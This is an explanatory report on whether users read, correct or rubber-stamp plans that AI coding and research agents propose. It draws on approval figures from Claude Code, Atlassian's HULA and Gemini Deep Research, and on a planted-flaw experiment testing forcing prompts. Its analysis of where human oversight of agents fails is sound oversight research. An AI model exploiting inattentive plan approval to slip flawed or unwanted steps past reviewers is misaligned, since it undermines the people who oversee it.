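# Whether users read, correct or simply approve the plans AI agents propose

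## What plan review is and how it can be measured

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a booking service. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goal, and excludes programs that only complete lines of code as a developer types. Many agents follow a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which they write a list of planned steps and then carry them out. In many products, the agent pauses before the first step and waits for the user. In plan review, the user reads, changes, rejects or approves the plan during this pause.

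The agent pauses so that the user can catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study plans for writing tasks, say that a plan in principle lets people check that the system has understood the request and will approach it correctly. They add that people may accept a coherent, plausible plan as uncritically as they accept other AI output.

### A plan with a flaw in it

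Suppose the secretary of a charity asks an agent to invite last year's volunteers to a training day on 14 May, leaving out anyone who has asked the charity to stop writing. The agent answers with this plan:

1. Open the spreadsheet of last year's volunteers.
2. Copy every e-mail address into a mailing list.
3. Write an invitation with the date, the place and a link for replies.
4. Send the invitation to the whole list.
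5. Record the replies in a new sheet.

The plan has no step that removes the people who opted out, and nobody can recall the messages once the agent reaches step 4. A secretary who compares the plan with the request will notice the missing step, but one who only asks whether the plan looks reasonable probably won't, because every listed step is sensible and the order is fine.

Ghosh and colleagues class this kind of error as a missing step. The same plan could also contain errors from their other categories. The agent might copy addresses from the donors' spreadsheet (an incorrect step), add an unwanted survey of local venues (an irrelevant step), or send the invitation before adding the location (a misordered step).

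Plans for programming work are longer and more technical. In a course, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tells engineers to ask for a plan that lists the files that will change, the order of the work and the tests that will show it was done correctly. The course also includes questions for the reviewer, such as what the change could break and which step is riskiest. The plan is ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) quotes Claude Code's instructions to its model, which are to write the plan to a file and signal when it is ready. The user then sees the file's contents.

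According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a user presented with a plan can approve it and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in the user's place. The user can also approve the plan but review each file edit, or keep the agent planning and explain what to change. Users can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly. The agent cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to skip permission checks.

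A user accepts a plan by approving it as it stands, edits it by changing the steps before any of them runs, and rejects it by refusing to let it run. Products do not always distinguish these actions. Claude Code's "no" option is worded "keep planning", so a user who likes a plan but wants one more step added may choose the same option as a user who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. A few recorded approvals may also be accidental, because Shift+Tab approves the plan at the approval prompt but switches between modes elsewhere in the program.

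Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without the scrutiny that would reveal any flaws. A secretary who approves a plan without reading it has rubber-stamped it, even if the plan is flawless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by how much the user still does, lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents whose user acts mainly as an approver.

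### Plans, single actions and finished work

Users also oversee agents at other checkpoints, and evidence about one may not apply to another. In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one action, such as running a command. In the charity's case, the prompt might read "Send 212 messages?" The secretary did ask for messages, and the number looks about right, but the prompt doesn't show how the agent built the list, which is where the mistake lies.

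Reviewing finished work, by contrast, shows the user what the agent actually did. The secretary could check the actual mailing list for names that should not be there, which is impossible with only a plan, but by then the messages would have been sent. The work can also go wrong when the plan is sound. For instance, the agent might plan to remove the opted-out volunteers but then read the wrong column. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately excluded this complication from their experiment by showing only drafts that followed their plans, so an error in the plan always reappeared in the draft.

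Dhanorkar and colleagues describe separate forms of oversight work: planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing its output afterwards, alongside the limits that developers set in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents confirm a task's goal and scope before starting, as well as asking about individual actions, and that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks. It also recommends checkpoints and rollback, so that developers can undo unwanted effects and need not catch every problem beforehand. Plan review therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. A bad plan for a draft report does little harm if the user will read the draft anyway. For step 4 above, reviewing the plan may be the last useful chance to catch a problem.

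### Detection, false alarms and trust

Researchers can measure plan review properly only if they know which plans are flawed. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* explains the same scheme for X-ray images in airport security. Stopping a dangerous bag is a hit, passing it is a miss, and stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm. Passing a harmless bag is a "correct rejection", because the screener has rejected the idea that something is wrong. The term can be confusing in plan review, where it means approving a sound plan.

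Two rates summarise the outcomes. The detection rate is the share of flawed plans that reviewers identify as flawed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound plans that they wrongly reject or change. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects every plan has a perfect detection rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

Researchers often describe the same errors in terms of reliance. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or doubting output that is right. If reviewers can only approve or reject, the overreliance rate is one minus the detection rate, and the underreliance rate is the false alarm rate. Calibrated trust means trusting sound output and distrusting flawed output. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, summarising older work on automation, notes that appropriate reliance depends on understanding what a system can and cannot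 do. A redesign that made users more trusting of every plan would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, without making their trust better calibrated.

The usual explanation for overreliance is automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even despite contradictory evidence. The idea comes from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying scenarios in highly computerised cockpits and described people using automated cues as a substitute for seeking out information themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers later documented the same tendency in medicine.

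*Automation*, a report by the psychologist Linda Skitka on work for NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Approving a plan whose third step is plainly wrong looks like a commission error. The charity secretary's mistake is closer to an omission error, because the plan left out opt-outs and so no one raised them.

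Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance, which researchers can count. A reviewer may approve a bad database migration because the agent proposed it, or because the reviewer knows too little about databases to see the problem. Skitka's experiment addressed this by comparing how a group with an automated monitoring aid and a group without one handled the same events. A comparable test of plan review would need a group that does the same task without seeing an agent's plan, perhaps by writing their own steps, to check whether they forget the opt-outs too.

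### Why an approval rate cannot reveal rubber-stamping

The easiest number for a company to collect is the share of plans that users approve. A small calculation shows why a high share isn't proof of rubber-stamping, or a lower one proof of care.

Take 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed. A careful reader catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound plans. A second reviewer reads nothing and rejects 12.5% of the plans at random. On average they produce the following:

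| | Careful reader | Random reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed plans rejected, out of 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Sound plans rejected, out of 90 | 4.5 | 11.25 |
| Total rejected | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Flawed plans that go ahead | 2 | 8.75 |

The approval rates are identical, yet the random reviewer lets through more than four times as many flawed plans.

In general, if *p* is the share of plans that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

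rejection rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

A product's records give the observed rate on the left-hand side, but many combinations of the three unknowns on the right-hand side would produce that same rate.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that the X-ray vocabulary comes from, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones and their general readiness to reject items. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI. The theory's standard measure of this ability is *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful reader scores about 2.5. The random reviewer scores zero, and would still score zero if they rejected half of all plans.

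An approval rate limits how many flawed plans a reviewer can have caught. Someone who approves 97 plans out of 100 has rejected three, and so has caught at most three flawed ones. If 10 were flawed, the reviewer missed at least seven, however carefully they read, but if only two were, the reviewer may have caught both. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and treats the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click through reflexively. That may well be true, but the company also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and attentive users would reject about 3% of prompts if about 3% should be rejected. Drawing a conclusion about attention from the approval rate therefore requires a separate estimate of how many prompts were dangerous.

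### What each kind of evidence can measure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) concerns finished code, but its three categories are also useful for plan review. They are perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a defect the researchers had planted). A person can do well on one of these and badly on another.

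Usage records, the data that a product logs automatically, belong on the behavioural side. They cover real work by large numbers of people and can include the choice made, the text of any edit and the time between showing the plan and the user's click, but they rarely show whether the plan was any good. A very fast approval rules out careful reading, since nobody reads a 400-word plan in two seconds. A slow approval is weak evidence of careful reading, because the user may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues also warn against equating activity with evaluation, since users can click without thinking about the plan or think hard about it without clicking.

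Tests with planted flaws, errors that researchers put into plans on purpose, fill that gap. They are the only one of these methods designed to measure both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. But the tests are artificial. Participants usually work on somebody else's task with nothing of their own at stake, which could make them less careful than usual, or more careful if they suspect they are being tested.

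Interviews and observation can explain choices that logs only record. When Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, they let participants say what oversight meant to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Such questions can reveal practices that no one thought to log, but they can't establish how common those practices are, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. Interviews also depend on people having noticed what they did, and people are unlikely to notice their own lapses of attention. Watching them work partly avoids this problem, but they may behave better when observed.

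Trust questionnaires measure users' perceptions, such as how confident they are in a plan on a scale from one to five, or whether they felt in control. An average confidence rating of four could reflect well-calibrated trust in good plans or complacency about bad ones. Researchers can't tell which from the rating alone, but they can check calibration by having the same people rate plans of known quality and seeing whether confidence drops for the flawed ones.

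Comparing outcomes can test whether review is worth the trouble. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, contrasts substantive monitoring with a symbolic gesture and calls oversight in general effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). In the cleanest test of plan review, researchers randomly assign people either to review plans or to let the agent run without review, then compare the quality of the results and the total time, including the time spent reading. Such a test can show that review helped without showing how. For example, the charity's secretary might overlook the missing step but remember, while reading the plan, that the venue has changed, which would improve the invitation even though the detection rate would still be zero.

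### What a sound planted-flaw test needs

The flaws have to be known in advance, and a reviewer has to be able to find them with the information on hand. They should also be believable. Ghosh and colleagues modeled theirs on misreadings and incomplete reasoning that an AI might produce. They showed every participant the same plans, so that differences between groups could not come from some people getting easier errors, and then compared participants' written feedback with the list of planted errors. Scoring reasons matters because a reviewer can reject a flawed plan by luck, as the random reviewer in the table does whenever it rejects one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, uses the term "right-reason hit" for cases where the overseer rejects a flawed item and correctly names the flaw.

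The test must include sound plans as well as flawed ones. Otherwise it can't measure how often reviewers flag sound plans by mistake, and reviewers who flag every plan will score well. The sound plans should be about as long and complicated as the flawed ones, so that reviewers can't pass just by flagging the messy ones.

A realistic rate of flaws is harder to arrange. Three of the five plans in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues contained an error, which gives plenty of data per participant but is probably more than most people would tolerate from a tool they use daily. Frequent errors may make reviewers more alert. They also change how often a rejection is correct, even if reviewers' skill stays the same. If 60 of 100 plans were flawed, the careful reader from the table would reject 50, 48 of them correctly. If only one were flawed, the same reader would reject between five and six,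 and nearly all of those plans would be sound. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related concern about an experiment in which a simulated aid gave radiologists wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms, and cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

Testing with rare flaws also requires more trials or more participants. Skitka's aid gave no alert for six events out of 100, so each participant had to complete eight trials of more than eight minutes each. In a test of permission prompts, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session and recruited 1,053 testers. One flaw per person is enough to estimate the group's detection rate, but not to tell whether someone who caught it was attentive or lucky.

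Finally, the reviewers should not know what the researchers are measuring. If reviewers are told to look for errors in a plan, the study measures what people can find when they try. That is useful, especially for comparing designs such as forcing prompts (questions that users must answer before they can go on), but it probably overstates what people find in ordinary use. Anthropic's testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour was being studied. The company changed only the text of the approval prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

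## How often users accept, reject or edit plans in real products

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to a post that Anthropic published on 7 August 2026 to explain why an automatic check would replace most permission prompts. Anthropic uses the plan figure as a contrast, to show that people push back more on some dialogues than on others. The biggest problem is that the post doesn't define "reject". It also omits the number of plans and users and the dates of the data.

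### What counts as a rejection

Users can answer "no" to a plan in Claude Code only by choosing "keep planning". Anthropic's documentation lists no separate option for a small correction, so the 39% almost certainly includes requests for changes, which may make up most of it.

The 39% may also include people who gave no answer. According to Anthropic's guide to the logs that companies can export from Claude Code, a decision about a tool call is recorded as a reject if the user chooses "no" or dismisses the prompt without answering. Claude Code also presents plans through a tool call, so the same rule may apply to them, although Anthropic does not confirm that it used this rule for the 39%. If it did, the figure includes users who pressed Escape to leave plan mode, as the documentation tells them to do.

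Direct edits probably count as approvals, because a user who rewrites half of a plan in a text editor still clicks "yes" at the end, even though such a rewrite is about as thorough as plan review gets.

Repeated revisions make the rejection rate harder to interpret, because a plan revised after a rejection presumably counts as a new plan. If every task eventually ends with an approved plan, a 39% rejection rate means 39 rejections for every 61 tasks. If 39 of those tasks needed one revision each, users asked for changes in 64% of tasks. But if 13 tasks needed three revisions each and the other 48 needed none, users asked for changes in only 21%.

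Some agents avoid the ambiguity by having no reject option. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one in which the user either approves the plan or sends it back with feedback for revision. Anyone reading that agent's logs could at least tell that the user wanted changes to the plans they sent back.

### How many flaws the 39% could include

Even with a clear definition, the figure would not be enough to tell how many flawed plans users caught. If 45 of every 100 plans were flawed, 39 rejections could include 36 flawed plans and 3 sound ones, or only 18 flawed plans and 21 sound ones.

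The 39% is still reasonable evidence that many users engage with plans. Rejecting a plan takes effort, because the user normally has to explain what should change and then wait for a new one. Someone clicking through without reading would be much more likely to approve. So most of the rejections probably came from people who had read at least part of the plan and wanted something different. The approvals are much harder to interpret, since they could come from users who read every line or none.

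A user may have a good reason to reject a sound plan. Reading it can remind them of a requirement they forgot to mention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Developers may be able to spot an unsuitable approach in a plan, but whether it is a flaw depends partly on their preferences.

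*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, according to a language model that labelled the transcripts. The two populations differ, so the comparison is loose, but the 39% rejection rate for plans seems fairly ordinary beside that figure, while the 3% rate for permission prompts seems unusually low. One reason may be that most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, though its test with 1,053 paid testers suggests that inattention also plays a part.

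The 3% excludes many commands that users had approved in advance. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. People who are tired of permission prompts can therefore turn many of them off, which removes those decisions from the count. Figures on plans are also selective, but the selection happens earlier, when users decide whether to ask for a plan.

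### Who works with plans

Plan mode is optional in Claude Code. Users can turn it on with a keyboard shortcut, for a single request with a command, or by default in the settings. Otherwise the agent can start work without presenting a plan for approval. The 39% therefore comes largely from people who wanted to see a plan first and may have expected to change it.

Anthropic encourages the habit in its course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, which has engineers start in plan mode, let the agent interview them and revise the plan until they are happy with it. An engineer who follows that advice will reject several plans on purpose. By contrast, Armin Ronacher, the programmer whose account of plan mode the previous section drew on, writes in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that he gave the agent every permission from the beginning, found plan mode's requests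 for approval annoying and "never really used" it. Anthropic's percentage therefore doesn't reflect how carefully he supervises his agent in other ways.

The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected contain 2,966 calls to the tool Claude Code uses to present a finished plan. At most about one session in six included such a call, and the share must be lower if some users asked for revisions. It could well be different elsewhere, because the dataset leans towards early adopters and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

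If Claude Code presented a plan to everyone, the rejection rate would probably fall, because many of the added users would just want the agent to start working. Two other products have made the plan a standard step.

### HULA at Atlassian

Atlassian makes Jira, software for tracking a team's tasks, which are called issues. In 2024 it gave its own engineers HULA, an agent inside Jira that plans and writes code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The engineer chooses an issue, and HULA proposes a list of files to change. The engineer can correct this list before HULA writes a plan for each file. The engineer can then edit the plan directly, add instructions and ask for a new version, or approve it. HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves the plan. The engineer reviews the code before opening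 a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared codebase.

After a trial with 45 engineers, Atlassian offered HULA to 260 people in early July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. During those two months, engineers used it on 663 issues:

| Stage | Issues left | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
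| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

The 82% is not directly comparable with Claude Code's implied approval rate of 61%, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted issues. An engineer who asked for three new versions of a plan and then approved the fourth counts as one approval and no rejections. They also don't report how many plans engineers edited, so the 433 approvals could include plans that were largely rewritten. The 94 unapproved plans were not necessarily bad, because the researchers treated any engineer who did not go on to the next step as having dropped out, which would include someone called away to a meeting.

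By far the largest drop came after engineers approved the plan. HULA produced code for 376 issues, but engineers opened pull requests for only 95 of them. Of the 433 issues with an approved plan, 56 (13%) ended in merged code. Good plans can also lead to bad code, so these figures don't show that engineers approved hundreds of bad plans. The 95 includes only pull requests that engineers opened with the button in HULA. They could also copy the code to a separate branch and work on it there, so some of the remaining code may have been useful.

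Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken HULA at least as far as the coding stage, and 109 of the 146 they invited replied. Of the respondents, 71% agreed that the chosen files were relevant to the issue, and 62% that the files matched their own approach. Fewer agreed with the planned changes. 41% said the changes matched the issue description accurately, and 36% said they matched how they would have approached the task.

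Engineers approved plans for 82% of issues, but fewer than half of the respondents thought the plans were accurate. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of issues, while the second is a share of people giving a general impression. Some respondents chose "neutral", and the researchers describe outright disagreement about the planning stage as low. Engineers may also have approved plans they considered mediocre, because approval only produced draft code that they were going to read anyway. Seeing the code may have been a quicker way to judge the idea than perfecting the plan.

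The HULA study also tested the quality of the plans separately, which is unusual. Before the rollout, the team ran HULA without human help on 369 completed Atlassian issues and compared the files it chose with the files engineers had changed. The two lists matched exactly for 15% of issues. On average, HULA found 30% of the files the engineers had changed.

If the plans in the deployment had been as poor as those in the test, and nobody had edited them, engineers would have approved at least 67 of every 100 with an imperfect list of files (82 approved, of which at most 15 had a perfect list). This is not an estimate of what happened, because the engineers chose which issues to give HULA and could correct the files and improve the issue description before approving a plan. Often, more than one set of files would also have been reasonable. Still, given the test results, the 82% approval rate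 is weak evidence that most of HULA's first attempts were right. Either the engineers made many corrections that the records don't show, or they were willing to proceed with flawed plans.

Approving a plan in HULA may have been harder to undo than the engineers wanted. In the survey, 14 people said they had difficulty going back to change the output of an earlier stage, so an engineer who noticed a flaw in the plan only after seeing the code could not easily return to fix it. In 17 responses, people suggested improvements to the workflow and interface, including freer movement between planning and coding.

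HULA ran on GPT-4, and these results are more than two years old. Current models write much better code, so the quality of the plans and engineers' willingness to approve them may have changed a lot.

### Gemini Deep Research

Google's Gemini Deep Research shows the user a plan of what it will look up before it searches the web and writes a report. Its product manager, Aarush Selvan, and technical lead, Mukund Sridhar, explained this design in *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a Latent Space podcast episode from around February 2025. A request such as "tell me about batteries" could mean many things, and a human assistant would ask some questions before spending hours on it. The team decided that the agent should propose a plan and let the user correct it, partly because people new to a topic often don't know what to ask for.

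Users mostly did not correct the plan. In early rounds of testing, the team saw that "no one was editing", so it added an edit button. Users could already change the plan by typing a message, but the team hoped the button would make them more aware of this. One speaker then admits to often just pressing start, and another replies that the team sees this too and that "most people hit start". The transcript puts both remarks under one host's name, but the "we" who ran the tests and watched the users must be the product's makers.

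The remark is useful because the makers were promoting the feature and their top tip for using the product was to edit the plan, so they had little reason to play it down. But they gave no figures. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, and it is unclear how many people took part in the early tests or whether the button changed anything. The remark is also nearly two years old and describes an early version of the product.

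A user who presses start without editing the plan may still have read it and found it sensible, as might happen with a demonstration question about how milk and meat rules differ between the United States and Europe. The makers also saw some value in a plan that nobody edits, because it gives the user an idea of why the report turned out as it did. This is a more modest purpose than catching errors, but users can benefit even if they only glance at the plan.

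Checking the plan before Deep Research started was important because, according to Latent Space, users could not edit it or continue the conversation while the agent was working. They could ask for changes once they had the report, but the makers said that most users did not go very deep with follow-up questions either. Users who neglected the plan therefore did not usually do so because they preferred to steer the agent later.

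### Decisions and edits outside the approval prompt

These figures all cover what happens after a plan is shown, but users can also shape a plan beforehand by giving detailed instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

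This makes it less likely that most users hand over the whole problem and accept whatever the agent returns. But it is weak evidence about how users review plans, because the analysis includes sessions without a formal plan and counts a decision in the user's first message the same as one made after reading a proposal. The charity secretary from the previous section decided what to do and who should and should not receive the invitation. A model reading that transcript would probably attribute most of the planning decisions to the secretary, even though the secretary then approved a plan that ignored one of them.

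A coding plan typically contains many details that Anthropic would classify as execution, such as the files to change and the commands to run. Users leave about 80% of execution decisions to the agent, so they may well read these details less critically or have no opinion about them. Anthropic's study did not test this.

Some tools save each plan as a text file, and developers occasionally add these files to a project's public history. In principle, this could provide a record of edits. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 open-source repositories in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in just ten of them. One repository contained 66 of the files, 64 of them from a single developer. Seven of the 85 files (8%) were revised in a later commit (a saved set of changes), and the other 78 appeared in only one.

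The 8% suggests that developers rarely return to a plan once they have saved it to the project's history, but it doesn't show how often they edit plans during review. Review takes place before the agent starts work, and a developer would usually save the plan after that, if at all. A file rewritten five times before the first commit would therefore look the same as one that nobody had read. Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most of the files are temporary records of a task, not documents that anyone maintains. Even that conclusion may not hold widely, because so many of the files came from one person.

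### How long users keep a plan open

No company or research group appears to have published figures on how long users look at an agent's plan before they answer, though this would not be difficult to measure. For permission decisions, Claude Code can already log how long it waited for the user and whether the user accepted or rejected, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide. The feature is still in beta and off by default, and the data go to the customer's own systems, so some large companies may have thousands of unpublished waiting times.

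Among public datasets, SWE-chat comes closest to showing how long users take to respond to a plan. It contains the agent's tool calls and the user's messages, so researchers could perhaps reconstruct that delay. Baumann and colleagues did not set out to measure it, and they note that their measure of user effort leaves out time spent reading and reviewing. Their measure of session time also drops every pause of more than two minutes, which is a sensible way to exclude breaks but would also exclude time spent carefully reading a plan without typing. The plan files that Abubakar and colleagues found averaged 876 words, which would take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

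SWE-chat shows that many user interruptions come just after the agent presents a plan. Presenting a plan accounts for 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. The 14.7% is a share of interruptions, not of plans, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 39%, but both figures suggest that at least some users notice the plan and object to it.

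### Why the products differ

In Claude Code, users reject about two plans in five. At Atlassian, engineers approved a plan for about four issues in five, and most users of Gemini Deep Research simply pressed start. Differences in how responses were counted and in who sees a plan could explain much of this variation, but three features of the products probably matter too.

One difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A poor plan in Deep Research wasted about five minutes and produced a disappointing report. A poor plan in HULA produced draft code that engineers could ignore, and they ignored most of HULA's code anyway. Claude Code can do more damage because approving a plan lets it edit files and run commands in the user's own project. The stakes have risen since Anthropic published its figures. A week later, auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscriptions, and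 the first "yes" on the plan menu now usually hands supervision of individual actions to a second model. For many users, approving the plan may be the last time the agent routinely asks them anything. If people respond to stakes, they should now read plans more carefully, but there are no newer figures to check this.

People may not match their care to the stakes this closely. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, even though a command can delete data without changing the code. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied much more between developers than between development activities. Habit may therefore explain their choices as much as their assessment of the risk does.

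Expertise is another likely factor. Deep Research is for people who want to learn about an unfamiliar topic, so they are less able to notice what a plan leaves out. Someone who knows nothing about food regulation can't tell whether a plan to compare milk and meat rules should include a step on labelling. Programmers who plan a change to their own code are much more likely to notice a missing step. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because 95% of the respondents to the HULA survey were software engineers and 71% had at least four years of experience in IT. Anthropic's analysis of sessions can't settle how much expertise matters, because its model's ratings of expertise were based partly on whether users corrected the agent. The section on trust covers how approval habits change as people gain experience with an agent.

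Ease of editing can also affect how often users reject plans. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which tests a plan mode for spreadsheets, notes that some coding tools keep the plan visible but that most do not let users change it in place. Its prototype lets users add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps themselves. This should encourage small corrections, because users don't have to describe the change and wait for a new plan. It would also lower the rejection rate even if users reviewed plans just as carefully, since those who have fixed a plan themselves have no reason to reject it. If the charity's secretary noticed the missing opt-out step and typed it into the plan, a count like Atlassian's would record an approval. If the secretary instead chose "no" in Claude Code and asked the agent to add the step, Anthropic's count would probably record a rejection.

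## Experiments with errors planted in AI plans

Unlike product records, experiments with planted flaws can show how many flawed plans people catch. Ghosh and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, which 214 people completed in July and August 2025. It measured how often people missed a planted error and whether forcing prompts helped them find it.

### Earlier work on forcing prompts

Researchers first tried forcing prompts on simpler AI output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people made decisions using AI recommendations, and forcing prompts reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the recommendations did. However, people tended to trust and like a design less when it improved their performance. The prompts also disproportionately benefited people with a high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

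Unlike a recommendation, which is a single answer, a plan has a series of steps, and its reader has to judge whether the whole approach suits the task. Ghosh and colleagues therefore wrote two new prompts based on the psychologist Diane Halpern's account of critical thinking. One asks what a step assumes, which Halpern would call argument analysis. The other asks what would happen if a step failed or changed, a form of hypothesis testing.

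### One task as a participant saw it

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. About 71% lived in the UK and the rest in the US. Each person worked through five writing tasks in the same order:

| Task | Planted error |
| --- | --- |
| Write a library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | Incorrect step: emphasise the positives, although many reviews are complaints |
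| Write an essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summarise council minutes for the mayor | Missing step: nothing covers the action items the mayor needs |
| Summarise a news article about Anne Frank for museum executives | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes and stress the diary's symbolic importance |

In the second task, the participant plays a researcher who has to report to an app's design team on the past month's user reviews. The reviews total 971 words. Some praise the dark mode or the tutorials, but many complain that notes fail to sync or that recurring reminders disappear.

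When the participant clicks the "AI Assist Me" button, a six-step plan appears, followed by a finished draft of 521 words. The first four steps are sensible: sort the reviews by theme, find the points that come up often, group them and choose quotations. Step 5, the planted error, is to emphasise "commonly cited positives" and prioritise general usability improvements. The last step is to turn everything into a coherent narrative. The draft follows the plan, so it describes a "largely positive user experience" and, near the end, dismisses the complaints as minor friction. A design team that relied on it would probably not learn that reminders are broken on Android.

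The participant then says how well they understand the plan and rates how close the plan and draft are to being ready, from one to five. The forcing prompt, if there is one, comes next. The participant then rates readiness again and writes feedback on how to improve the plan or draft, or enters "No feedback". Participants can earn a bonus for good feedback.

Ghosh and colleagues judged overreliance and underreliance from this written feedback, so nobody had to click "approve" or "reject".

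### The prompts in the four conditions

Each participant saw the same kind of prompt in all five tasks. The 60 people in the control group had no forcing prompt and just clicked "Proceed".

The 45 people in the assumptions group had to open at least one step of the plan and say what assumptions lay behind it. They could tick suggested answers or write their own. For step 5 of the app task, one suggestion was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence and that this matters most. The other was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive.

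The 50 people in the what-if group chose the step they considered most critical and described what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 people answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

Some of the suggested assumptions nearly give the error away, which is a problem for this comparison. Anyone who opened step 5 of the app task read that a balanced report might be better. In the council task, where the plan leaves out the action items, a suggestion under the last step reads "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". Participants did not have to open those steps, but on average they opened more than one step per task. The what-if prompt used the same wording for every task and contained no such hints. It also covered only steps that were in the plan, so it gave little help with noticing a missing one.

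An advantage for the assumptions prompt could therefore come from its hints rather than from the kind of thinking it was meant to encourage. The design may still work in a product, because GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the suggestions, could write them for real plans too. But part of the benefit would then come from the model checking the plan a second time, and not all of it from the user's reflection.

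### Effects on overreliance

Participants gave accurate feedback less often on the three flawed tasks, where they had to spot an error, than on the two sound ones, where they had to leave good work alone. The experiment can't show which kind of error is hardest to spot, because each kind appeared in only one task and the tasks differed in length, difficulty and position in the sequence.

Across all five tasks, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both prompts, the control group and the what-if group. On the flawed tasks, overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons).

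Ghosh and colleagues plot the overreliance rates in a bar chart, but the effect size they report (Cramér's *V* = 0.19) gives an idea of the gap. For two groups of about this size and a yes-or-no outcome, it corresponds to a difference of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless nearly everyone or hardly anyone missed the errors. So the assumptions group probably caught 15 to 20 more of every 100 flawed plans than the what-if group.

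This difference is substantial, but it is between two prompts. According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which suggests a comparison with no prompt, but the result of that comparison was not significant. The control group's overreliance rate may have been between those of the two prompt groups. If so, part of the gap could arise because the what-if prompt made people worse at finding errors, perhaps by directing their attention to steps that were correct.

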